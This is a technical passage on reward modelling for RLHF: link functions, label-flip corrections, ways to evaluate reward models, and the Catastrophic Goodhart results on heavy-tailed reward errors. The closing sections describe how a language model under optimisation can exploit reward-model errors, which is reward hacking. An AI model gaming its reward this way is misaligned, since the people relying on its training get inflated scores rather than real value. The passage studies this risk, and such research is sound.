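Write Δ for r(A) − r(B), where A is the response that the person preferred. Suppose the person perceives this difference plus some noise and chooses A when the total is positive. If the noise is symmetric around zero and F is its distribution function, then

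P(A preferred to B) = P(noise > −Δ) = F(Δ).

The negative log-likelihood of one comparison is therefore −log F(Δ), where F is the link function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) requires a link function to increase with the difference in reward and to satisfy F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that the model treats the two responses alike.

For generalized Gaussian noise,

F(Δ) = ½ + ½ sign(Δ) × G(1/p, (|Δ|/α)^p),

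where G is the regularized lower incomplete gamma function, available in standard numerical libraries. At p = 2 this is the Thurstone model. At p = 1 it is ½ exp(Δ/α) when Δ is negative and 1 − ½ exp(−Δ/α) otherwise. The Bradley-Terry link is logistic, so it lies outside the family.

What the loss treats as noise may be disagreement between annotators, even if each annotator is consistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives both standard links from annotators who have different biases but each always give the same answer to the same comparison. The answers are random only because the annotator is drawn at random.

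Comparisons also have a one-sided loss, unlike ratings. A predicted rating can be too high or too low, but once the reward model ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap between the two predicted rewards always lowers the loss, though by smaller and smaller amounts. The shape of the noise therefore matters most for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

As with ratings, the loss is convex in Δ only when p is at least 1. However, p = 1 no longer needs smoothing, because the gradient of −log F(Δ) is continuous at zero, whereas the gradient of an absolute residual jumps there.

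### Noise on each response

If the rating errors for two responses are independent and follow a generalized Gaussian distribution with shape p, their difference is also generalized Gaussian only when p = 2, the ordinary Gaussian case.

The difference is generalized Gaussian only when p = 2, as its tails and kurtosis show. Far from zero, its log-density still falls in proportion to |e|^p, with the same p as the original noise. A generalized Gaussian difference would therefore have the same shape parameter as the noise, and so the same excess kurtosis. But taking a difference halves the excess kurtosis, so it must be zero, which gives p = 2. (In the limiting case of uniform noise, the difference has a triangular density, which is not generalized Gaussian.) *New Results On the Sum of Two Generalized Gaussian Random Variables* (2015) derives the density of the sum, which by symmetry is also the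 density of the difference, and studies how well a generalized Gaussian approximates it.

A developer who assumes Laplace noise on each response should therefore not use the p = 1 link. The correct probability that a response wins despite being worse by d is ½ exp(−d/α)(1 + d/(2α)), and the p = 1 link omits the factor 1 + d/(2α). At d = 2α, the correct probability is 13.5%, twice the 6.8% given by the p = 1 link.

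The p = 1 link corresponds to independent exponential noise on each response, which is simple but skewed, because the difference between two independent exponential variables with the same rate follows a Laplace distribution. For p above 2, independent errors with a common distribution can't produce a generalized Gaussian difference. The Fourier transform of the difference's density could never be negative, but that of a generalized Gaussian density with p above 2 is negative at some frequencies. For these values of p, the link only makes sense as a model of the difference itself.

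Even unlimited comparisons of pairs would not usually identify the distribution of the noise on each response. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, examined when two noise distributions predict the same choices. If the noise is independent across responses, a model matches Bradley-Terry on pairs if and only if the difference between two responses' noise is logistic. Gumbel noise has this property, and so do other, less natural distributions. Gaussian noise is the important exception, because no other distribution gives all the same predictions for pairs.

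Asking people to choose the best of three responses removes the ambiguity for Bradley-Terry, because Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise is then possible. He also showed that the noise must be Gumbel if choice probabilities stay the same when every option is copied the same number of times. For example, someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk would be just as likely to end up with coffee if offered ten identical cups of each. Only the noise on the difference matters for training on pairs, so from here on p refers to that noise.

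### How hard a misranked pair pulls

When the reward model ranks a pair badly wrong, Δ is large and negative, and the loss is approximately

(|Δ|/α)^p + (p − 1) log(|Δ|/α) + log(2Γ(1/p)).

The first term dominates, so the loss grows like the p-norm loss on a rating with a residual of |Δ|. The Thurstone loss behaves like p = 2 in this tail. The Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + exp(−Δ)), approaches |Δ| there, so it behaves like p = 1 even though logistic noise is not Laplace noise.

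The table shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the person's answer. All four noise distributions have a variance of 3.29, the same as the standard logistic.

| Link | Δ = 3 | Δ = 0 | Δ = −3 | Δ = −6 | Δ = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (p = 1) | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| p = 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
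| Thurstone (p = 2) | 0.06 | 0.44 | 1.14 | 1.97 | 3.73 |

The two links give nearly the same gradient for pairs that the model ranks correctly or only slightly wrong. At Δ = −6, the Thurstone gradient is about twice as large as the Bradley-Terry gradient, and at Δ = −12 it is nearly four times as large. Matching the variances is only a convention, since training can rescale the scores, but the Thurstone gradient grows with the size of the mistake at any scale.

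Bradley-Terry therefore already bounds the pull of each comparison, as p = 1 does for each rating. Switching to Thurstone because Gaussian noise sounds more natural removes that bound. It also creates a numerical problem, because Φ(Δ) rounds to zero for very negative gaps and its logarithm becomes infinite. Library functions that compute log Φ directly avoid this.

### Labels flipped at a constant rate

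Bounded pull is still not enough if people sometimes press the wrong button regardless of how different the responses are. Under every link in the family, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero as the gap grows. Under Bradley-Terry, it is 0.25% at a gap of 6 and about 0.0006% at a gap of 12. If 5% of answers are flipped by accident, the actual probability is about 5% at both gaps.

The flipped answers then dominate the training of easy pairs. At a predicted gap of 6, an answer that contradicts the model's prediction has a gradient of size 0.998 and one that agrees has a gradient of size 0.0025, so a single flipped answer outweighs about 400 correct ones. The gap shrinks until the gradients from flipped and correct answers balance. With 5% of answers flipped, it can't exceed log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, however much better one response is. Laplace and Thurstone links with the same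 variance have almost the same ceiling, and a p below 1 also leads to a ceiling.

This compresses large gaps more than small ones. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 6, 3 and 0. Fitted separately, the two gaps of 3 would each become 2.28 and the gap of 6 would become 2.90. No set of scores can produce all three gaps, since 2.28 + 2.28 is 4.56, not 2.90. If all three pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry training gives gaps of 1.95, 1.95 and 3.89.

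The direct remedy is to include the flips in the probability. If people flip their answers at a rate ε,

P(A preferred to B) = ε + (1 − 2ε)F(Δ).

This is the same as saying that a fraction 2ε of answers are random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes that 10% of answers are random, because people's error rate does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. That makes ε 5%, so the probability of any answer can't drop below 5% and the loss for one comparison can't exceed 3.0. With a logistic F, the pull peaks at about 0.63 near Δ = −1.5 and falls to 0.04 at Δ = −6, much as the pull of the Student-t loss weakens for distant ratings.

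Two other corrections look similar but work differently. Label smoothing gives each answer a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite answer a weight of ε. It appears as cDPO in a table of losses compiled by Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. The other is an unbiased correction, which subtracts the part of the loss that flips add on average:

[(1 − ε) × loss for the observed answer − ε × loss for the opposite answer] / (1 − 2ε).

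The next table compares the methods under Bradley-Terry with ε = 5%. The first two columns give the pull at a predicted gap of 6. The last column gives the gap each method would learn from unlimited comparisons of a pair whose true gap is 6, if 5% of the answers are flipped.

| Loss | Pull of a contradicting answer | Pull of an agreeing answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.998 | 0.002 | 2.90 |
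| Label smoothing | 0.948 | −0.048 | 2.23 |
| Mixture formula | 0.043 | 0.002 | 6 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.053 | 0.058 | 6 |

Label smoothing discourages extreme scores, which may reduce overfitting, but it makes the compression worse. The mixture formula and the unbiased correction both recover the true gap. The mixture formula does this by nearly ignoring answers that contradict a confident prediction, while the unbiased correction increases the effect of agreeing answers to offset the contradicting ones. The mixture loss is not convex, so it can also ignore correct answers about pairs that the model has confidently misranked. The unbiased loss falls without limit as the gap grows when an answer agrees with the model, so a network that memorises its labels can keep lowering the loss by inflating the scores.

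Both depend on a good estimate of ε. If nobody flips answers but the developer assumes 5% of answers are flipped, a pair that people judge the same way 90% of the time gets a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20 under the mixture formula. A pair with more than 95% agreement has no finite best gap.

The flip rate may also vary from one response to another. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, address this for yes-or-no judgments of single responses, such as likes and dislikes. They allow the two kinds of error to have different rates, μ(x) for a good response marked bad and ν(x) for a bad one marked good:

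P(marked good) = (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)) × P(really good) + ν(x).

Noisy labels alone can't generally determine these rates, so the method also uses a small set of clean labels. A network predicts the two rates for each response, and the method uses them to correct the labels for the expected flips. Training adjusts the rates until the corrected labels, together with the content of the responses, match the clean set as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on the unbiased correction.

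To test this, Pan and colleagues turned the scores in three datasets into good-or-bad labels, kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped some of the remaining labels. The table shows the share of variance in clean test labels that each reward model explained (R²). A negative value means that the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
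|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all, unbiased correction | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate flip rates, mixture formula | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate flip rates, unbiased correction | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The separate rates brought most of the gain, and the unbiased correction beat the mixture formula on all three datasets. The full method had the best R² of the more than 20 methods the researchers compared, but several others had a lower mean absolute error. On HelpSteer, the lowest was 0.076, against 0.163 for the full method. Language models trained with the corrected reward model were also safer. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.665 when trained with the uncorrected one.

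These results come from simulated flips whose rates varied with the response, which is the kind of noise the method assumes. Pan and colleagues leave pairwise comparisons to future work. Their example also shows that the idea is hard to apply to people. Some annotators prefer a response that offers practical help, and others prefer one that offers empathy. The researchers treat the first preference as true and the second as noise, but this is sincere disagreement of the kind discussed earlier, and correcting it would overrule one group.

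### What yes-or-no answers reveal about the noise

Comparisons contain no information about the scale of the noise. Doubling every score and α together leaves every probability unchanged, so a developer can set α to 1 and let training determine the spread of the scores. The choice still matters when the language model trains against the reward model, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty τ for moving away from the starting model. τ therefore needs retuning whenever the link changes.

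In direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, a setting called β acts as an inverse noise scale. Kruzhilov shows that β also multiplies the gradient in both the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models. With a fixed learning rate, a small language model's KL divergence from its starting point was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The model hardly moved at much smaller values of β. The loss depends only on β times the gap, so losses at different values of β are not comparable, just as p-norm losses at different values of p are not.

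The shape of the noise is visible in principle, but not from one pair. However often people compare A with B, any link can match the result by adjusting the gap. It takes a third response to test the link, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The links then disagree about how often A beats C:

| Noise on the difference | A beats C |
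|---|---|
| Laplace (p = 1) | 92.0% |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 94.1% |
| Gaussian (p = 2) | 95.4% |
| Uniform (p = ∞) | 100% |

These differences are small. Distinguishing Bradley-Terry from Thurstone at the usual 5% level would take roughly 2,200 comparisons of each of the three pairs, and even then the test would succeed only about half the time. Distinguishing p = 1 from p = 2 would take a few hundred of each. Flipped answers make the models harder to distinguish. Suppose 2% of answers are flipped, and A still beats B, and B still beats C, 80% of the time. Thurstone then predicts that A beats C about 94.3% of the time, almost the same as Bradley-Terry without flips.

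Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, give a formal test of whether comparisons fit a chosen link:

1. Split the comparisons of each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the scores to the first half.
3. Use the second half to estimate the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities, corrected for chance variation, and add these up over all pairs.
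4. Simulate data from the chosen link with many random sets of scores, and reject the link if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The third step needs at least two comparisons of a pair in the second half. If every pair among n items receives k comparisons, the smallest average error in probability that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons per pair. The guarantees cover Bradley-Terry and Thurstone but not the p = 1 link, because they require the loss to curve everywhere and the p = 1 loss is a straight line for misranked pairs.

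A rejection may have causes other than the shape of the noise. People may favour whichever response they see first, or their preferences may form a cycle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce a cycle under any link, so changing p would not help. In this example, the comparisons favour a and b over c and d in average log-odds, but Bradley-Terry training gives a and b a lower average reward.

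Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, training still finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears, so the model fits common pairs best. They also show that a Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, whatever people's noise looks like, if a developer generates the preferred responses from one source and the rejected ones independently from another. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second.

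Ordinary preference datasets are poorly suited to testing the link. Sun and colleagues contrast chatbot leaderboards, where 130 language models received over 1.7 million comparisons, with reward-model datasets, which typically compare each response only once. If every prompt has just two responses, there is no third response with which to check that the gaps add up, so only the network's assumptions about similar responses limit which links could fit. A developer who wants to estimate p from comparisons should choose a few dozen prompts, generate several responses of clearly different quality to each, and collect many judgments of every pair.

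### Learning the link function or doing without it

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) avoids the problem by treating the link as an unknown increasing curve, and trains the language model directly. The language model's probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, imply a reward gap for every pair. The simplest of the paper's three methods fits the best increasing curve from gaps to answers for each candidate model, then picks the model with the highest likelihood. Refitting the curve can make the loss surface rough, so the second method estimates the curve by averaging the answers at similar gaps. The third only tries to rank pairs by how likely the first response is to win.

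The scale of the rewards again can't be separated from the unknown curve, so a limit on how far the language model may move has to fix it. To recover the rewards up to scale, Kallus also needs comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt, with a rich enough range of gaps. A dataset with two responses per prompt doesn't meet this condition. The reasoning is the general form of the A, B and C argument. An increasing curve can stretch the gaps and still leave them adding up correctly only if it is a straight line.

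Developers can use the same idea to check an ordinary reward model. They can group held-out comparisons by predicted gap and plot how often people chose the higher-scoring response. If the curve levels off at 95% instead of approaching 100%, flipped answers are a more likely explanation than a wrong p.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) goes further and uses only the sign of the difference. It is a method for general reinforcement learning and has no reward model. At each step, the algorithm makes a small random change to the policy (the rule that chooses actions), collects several comparisons between the old and new behaviour, and takes a majority vote. It then moves the policy in the direction of the change if the vote favours the new behaviour, and in the opposite direction if it favours the old. The link only has to be smooth, symmetric and increasing.

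This method needs new human judgments throughout training, since every step requires its own vote. A majority can also favour the policy with the lower average reward, as in the earlier Pell Grant example. Zhang and Ying reduce this risk by asking people to compare batches of behaviour instead of single examples. But they acknowledge that people can't judge large batches accurately, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size.

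Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model may not need the right link, because it only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Bradley-Terry training has this property, and so does a simpler method that trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues, which counts wrongly predicted choices, is also designed to recover the order.

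Ranking responses correctly is enough to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, but reinforcement learning maximises an average score, which depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose one language model's responses always score 3, while another's score 1 or 4.5 equally often. The first model has the higher average, 3 against 2.75. Squaring every score preserves the order of the responses but gives the second model the higher average, 10.6 against 9. A wrong link function can therefore harm RLHF even if every pair is ranked correctly.

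### Graded comparisons

Much of this difficulty disappears if people also say how much better one response is, as on HelpSteer2's scale from −3 to 3. Write y for the graded answer, positive when A is better. We can then define a residual, y − (r(A) − r(B)), and minimise the p-norm loss

Σ|y − (r(A) − r(B))|^p.

Graded comparisons, in which people say how much better one response is than another, make reward learning a regression problem again. The answers fix the unit of the scores, though still not their overall level, and a developer can estimate p from held-out residuals as with ratings. Graded comparisons also have an advantage over ratings, since a person who scores everything one point too high adds the same point to both responses and the bias cancels in the difference.

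But the ends of the scale cause trouble sooner. If A is 2 points better than B and B is 2 points better than C, A should be 4 points better than C, and nobody can answer 4. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, offer a family of models that handles this. It starts from a root law f(y), the distribution of answers when two options are equally good. For a gap Δ, the model multiplies the root law by exp(yΔ) and rescales it to a total probability of 1. The loss for one comparison is

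log M(Δ) − yΔ,

where M(Δ) is the average of exp(yΔ) under the root law.

If the only possible answers are −1 and 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss, with scores in units half as fine. If the root law is Gaussian with variance v, then log M(Δ) = vΔ²/2, and completing the square gives

vΔ²/2 − yΔ = (y − vΔ)²/(2v) − y²/(2v).

The last term doesn't depend on the scores, so maximum likelihood minimises the squared error between y and vΔ. Bradley-Terry and squared error therefore belong to the same family. The p-norm losses with p ≠ 2 don't, because multiplying by exp(yΔ) shifts a Gaussian without changing its shape but distorts every other generalized Gaussian.

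The model never predicts an impossible answer when its root law puts equal weight on the seven answers from −3 to 3. Fageot and colleagues rescale such answers to lie between −1 and 1. A gap of 2 on their scale gives an average answer of 2.0 out of 3, and doubling the gap to 4 raises the average only to 2.6. Under squared error, the expected answer would double.

A limited scale also limits how strongly a mistaken answer can pull on the scores. Suppose the predicted gap is 6 and someone gives the strongest possible answer in the other direction, −1. Under a Gaussian root law with a variance of 1, the answer's pull is 7 and keeps growing with the gap. Under a root law that is uniform between −1 and 1, the pull is 1.83 and can never exceed 2. A uniform root law is quite different from uniform noise around the gap, which would be p = ∞. Fageot and colleagues prove that with a bounded scale and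 a Gaussian prior on the scores, one comparison can move the scores only by a limited amount, and that there is no such limit with a Gaussian root law. For every root law, the loss is convex, and strengthening an answer in a response's favour never lowers that response's score.

Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos to guide recommendations, uses the uniform version with 21 possible answers. In simulations with 500 items, the scores became more accurate as the number of possible answers grew. But the simulated answers came from the model itself, so the experiment doesn't show that people can use 21 levels reliably.

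These guarantees apply when every item has its own free score. Such a model gives a score of zero to anything nobody has compared, so it is useless as a reward model for new responses. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) extends it by computing scores from an item's features, and shows how easily the last guarantee then breaks. Suppose a score is a weight times one feature, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. If someone prefers A to B, the weight decreases, which lowers both scores. A third response that doesn't have the feature may then overtake A. The paper identifies features that prevent this, such as membership of separate categories, but the internal features of a language model aren't guaranteed to prevent it.

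A zero on a graded scale can also mean either that the responses are about equally good or that the person is torn between them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that standard comparison models treat both cases as a small difference in score. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. For subjective qualities such as humour or tact, it may be worth offering "about equal" and "can't decide" as separate answers, and leaving the "can't decide" answers out of the regression.

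## Checking whether the chosen loss improved the reward model

To find out whether a new loss helped, a developer can train reward models with it and with squared error on the same ratings, using several random seeds for each, and compare them in four ways:

1. The likelihood they give to held-out ratings.
2. How well they rank responses that many people have rated again.
3. How much their scores suffer when someone deliberately corrupts the training ratings.
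4. What people think of the responses they select as best.

The later tests require more resources but better match how a reward model is used. A difference smaller than the usual spread between random seeds is not good evidence for either loss.

### Held-out likelihood and squared error

For the first test, the developer estimates p and α on one set of held-out ratings and computes the full negative log-likelihood, including the normalising constant, on another. A lower value means the noise model predicts ratings better, but the reward model's scores may not have improved. Suppose the noise is Laplace with a standard deviation of 1, and training at p = 1 instead of p = 2 halves the reward model's own mean squared error, from 0.01 to 0.005. Switching the noise model from Gaussian to Laplace lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.072 per rating even if no score changes. Under a fixed Gaussian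 noise model, the better scores lower it by only 0.0025. The developer can separate the two effects by evaluating both reward models under both noise models.

Mean squared error on held-out ratings favours p = 2 when ratings are skewed, although it seems a simpler test. For the earlier response rated 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, a model trained at p = 2 predicts 3.8 and one trained at p = 1 predicts 3. The mean squared error is 0.96 for the p = 2 model and 1.6 for the p = 1 model, while the mean absolute error is 0.96 and 0.8 respectively. Each model has the lower error on the measure it was trained to minimise.

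An error measure that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can rank a useless forecast first. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and compared a forecaster who always knew its true mean with one who predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster had a lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 versus 0.96), because the price was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean.

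With symmetric noise, squared error is a fair way to compare reward models trained with different losses. The noise adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error, so the more accurate model still has the lower total. With skewed ratings, the developer has to decide whether the score should represent the mean or the median before comparing models.

### Ranking responses that many people have rated

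That decision also affects the second test, because ranking responses by their mean rating favours p = 2 and ranking them by their median favours p = 1. After making the decision, the developer collects many ratings for each of a few hundred responses and measures how often each reward model puts a pair in the right order.

Even a perfect reward model would have less than 100% accuracy when tested against noisy ratings. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and two responses have true means 0.3 apart. Averaging ten ratings per response ranks the two correctly 75% of the time, and averaging 50 does so 93% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the best attainable accuracy from half of each item's annotators and scores the model on the other half. Using the same annotators for both would fit the estimate to their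 noise.

Accuracy also depends on which responses are in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmark pairs can mislead, since reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the language model's current outputs. In the experiments of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the training prompts was much better than accuracy on a public benchmark at predicting which reward model would improve the language model most. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes two reward models that scored 68.7 and 60.0 on the benchmark but produced language models that scored 59.8 and 59.5. The re-rated responses should therefore come from the language model the developer intends to train.

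### Corrupting ratings on purpose

For the third test, the developer replaces 5%, 10% and 20% of the training ratings with random ones, retrains the reward model with each loss, and tests it on clean ratings. A harsher version reverses some ratings, so that a 5 becomes a 1. Experiments on comparisons usually swap the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does.

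Ranking accuracy alone can miss much of the damage from noisy labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of labels and found that accuracy and the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses did not fall together. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the gap for a small model, and about 33% halved it for a larger one. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, when the labels carry no information about preferences. Score gaps and the correlation with length are therefore worth recording as well as accuracy.

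*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted HelpSteer2's graded comparisons and found that a systematic shift hardly changed performance, but random labels reduced it. Accuracy on RewardBench was still 75.7% when half the labels were random, but 53.2% when all of them were random.

This test favors a low p because a low p is less sensitive to random ratings. The result is useful only if the real ratings contain similar errors at a similar rate. If p = 1 does better with 20% of ratings corrupted but worse with 5%, the developer needs to estimate the real error rate, for instance from repeated ratings. The test also can't show whether the loss is suppressing sincere minority opinions.

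### Judging the responses a reward model selects

The last test is the most direct. For each of several hundred prompts, the language model writes n responses and each reward model selects the one it scores highest. People then compare the two selections without knowing which reward model chose which. Prompts where both select the same response can be skipped. With 400 prompts left, a reward model has to win about 55% of the comparisons for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

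Increasing n makes the test harder, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model overrates. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the original distribution of responses is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.0 for n = 405.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* varied n over this range, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. With GRM, an established method, the selected responses got worse as n grew, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model improved the language model. ODIN, another method, showed the opposite pattern. Best-of-n selection is therefore a good test of a reward model that will be used for selection, but it can't replace a trial run of reinforcement learning.

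### A simulation with known rewards

With real ratings nobody knows the true rewards, so it is hard to tell why one loss did better. A simulation avoids this problem and runs on an ordinary computer:

1. Give each of 2,000 responses 20 independent standard Gaussian features, and let its true reward be a weighted sum of them, with the weights scaled so that rewards have a standard deviation of 1.
2. Give each response one rating, equal to its reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Use generalized Gaussian noise with p = 1, 1.5, 2 and 4 in separate runs, and then the earlier mixture in which 10% of ratings have four times the standard deviation of the rest.
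3. Make a second version of each dataset by adding 3 to every rating, rounding to the nearest whole number, and cutting off the results at 1 and 5.
4. Fit a linear reward model to every dataset with p fixed at 1, 1.5, 2 and 4, with p estimated from held-out ratings, with the Huber loss, and (for the rounded data) with an ordered probit model.
5. Measure ranking accuracy against the true rewards of 10,000 new responses.
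6. Repeat everything 200 times, fitting all the losses to the same datasets each time.

A sample of generalized Gaussian noise is a gamma variable with shape 1/p and scale 1, raised to the power 1/p, multiplied by α and given a random sign. Setting α = √(Γ(1/p)/Γ(3/p)) gives a standard deviation of 1.

We can predict the results for the unrounded data from the earlier variance formula. The error in a new response's score has a variance of about 20V/2,000, and the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is about 1 − arctan(√(20V/2,000))/π.

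| Noise | Loss with p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (Laplace) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| p = 1.5 | 96.7% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| p = 2 (Gaussian) | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Mixture of careful and erratic ratings | 97.3% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

The largest gain over squared error is one percentage point, even though the median needs only half as many ratings as the mean to reach the same accuracy under Laplace noise. With 100 ratings per feature, the scores are accurate enough that most mistakes involve nearly equal responses. Gains should be larger with fewer ratings.

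The simulation would support tuning p if an estimated p beat both p = 2 and a fixed p = 1.5 on the mixture and the rounded ratings, and did almost as well as p = 2 under Gaussian noise. Each loss winning on its own kind of noise would be weaker evidence, because that is expected. If p = 1.5 did as well as the estimated p everywhere, the simulation would support a robust default but not the effort of estimating p. Evidence against tuning p would include the Huber loss or the ordered probit model doing better on the rounded ratings, or the gains disappearing when a neural network replaced the linear model.

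### Noise in the ratings and error in the reward

All these tests compare losses by their effect on the trained reward model's scores, because rating noise differs from reward error. As before, rating noise is how far a person's rating departs from the quantity the reward should represent, and reward error is how far the reward model's score departs from that quantity. The language model trains only on the scores, so rating noise affects it only through them.

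The noise in the ratings and the errors in the reward model's scores can have very different distributions. In the simulation, Laplace noise in the ratings leads to nearly Gaussian errors in the scores, because each fitted weight averages across 2,000 ratings. Even perfectly consistent ratings can lead to large reward errors. If no rated answer was longer than a page, and the longer ones among them were better, the reward model may score a ten-page answer far too high.

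A well-chosen p reduces only the part of the reward error that comes from rating noise. Suppose that part has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an independent error, such as a bias towards long answers, has a standard deviation of 0.5. Under Laplace noise, switching from p = 2 to p = 1 halves the variance of the first part, which reduces the total standard deviation from 0.510 to 0.505.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

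Training against a reward model favours the responses it overrates, so the tails of the reward error matter as well as its typical size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved theorems about how these tails affect RLHF. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error.

They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t above 0, exp(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows. For a generalized Gaussian, this product behaves like exp(tx − (x/α)^p), apart from a factor that changes more slowly.

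- If p is below 1, tx eventually outgrows (x/α)^p however small t is, so the distribution is heavy-tailed.
- If p = 1, the exponent is (t − 1/α)x. The product shrinks whenever t is below 1/α, so the distribution is light-tailed.
- If p is above 1, the product shrinks for every t, so the distribution is light-tailed.

Laplace errors therefore count as light-tailed here, although their tails are heavier than a Gaussian's.

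The main theorem concerns a starting model whose rewards are heavy-tailed. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, there is a language model that achieves that average while staying within that divergence. To construct one, give a total probability of c/t to responses with rewards above t. This raises the average reward by about c or more, at a KL cost of roughly

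(c/t) × log(1/P(U > t)).

For a generalized Gaussian, the KL divergence is about c × t^(p−1)/α^p, which shrinks to zero as t grows only if p is below 1. With c = α = 1 and p = 0.5, it is 0.027 at t = 100 and 0.0086 at t = 10,000. With p = 1, it stays close to 1. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value of the responses need not improve at all, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

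If rewards are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward. If, in addition, the errors are independent of true value and true value has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty makes the average true value grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar division when they kept only responses with rewards above a threshold and then raised the threshold. If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to its starting level. Their condition for unlimited improvement is that P(X > x + 1)/P(X > x) approaches zero as x grows, where X is the error. This is stricter than requiring a light tail. A generalized Gaussian meets it only if p is above 1, so neither result covers Laplace errors, which have p = 1.

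These theorems are a weak guide to real training. The heavy-tailed result shows that bad language models exist within the KL limit, but training may not find them. The reassuring results require errors to be independent of true value, which is probably false of real errors. In one of the paper's counterexamples, true value and errors are both Gaussian, but errors occur only for responses of middling value. Selecting for ever higher rewards then picks out middling responses with large errors, so the average true value of the selected responses approaches the average before selection.

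The researchers also examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores looked approximately Gaussian for the Pythia model on 30,000 random token sequences and for Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence that Starling scored 1.9 points above average, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. This suggests the errors were light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

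Limiting a reward model's scores to between 1 and 5 would be enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because the scores would be bounded. A score can still be wrong by up to four points, and a language model can learn to exploit that error.

### Later work on tails

Later papers confirm that the tail of the error matters but show that it does not alone determine the effect of optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs in their setting. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and value are independent. In one of its cases, large errors tend to occur on low-value responses, and the true value falls faster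 under optimisation when the error has a lighter tail.

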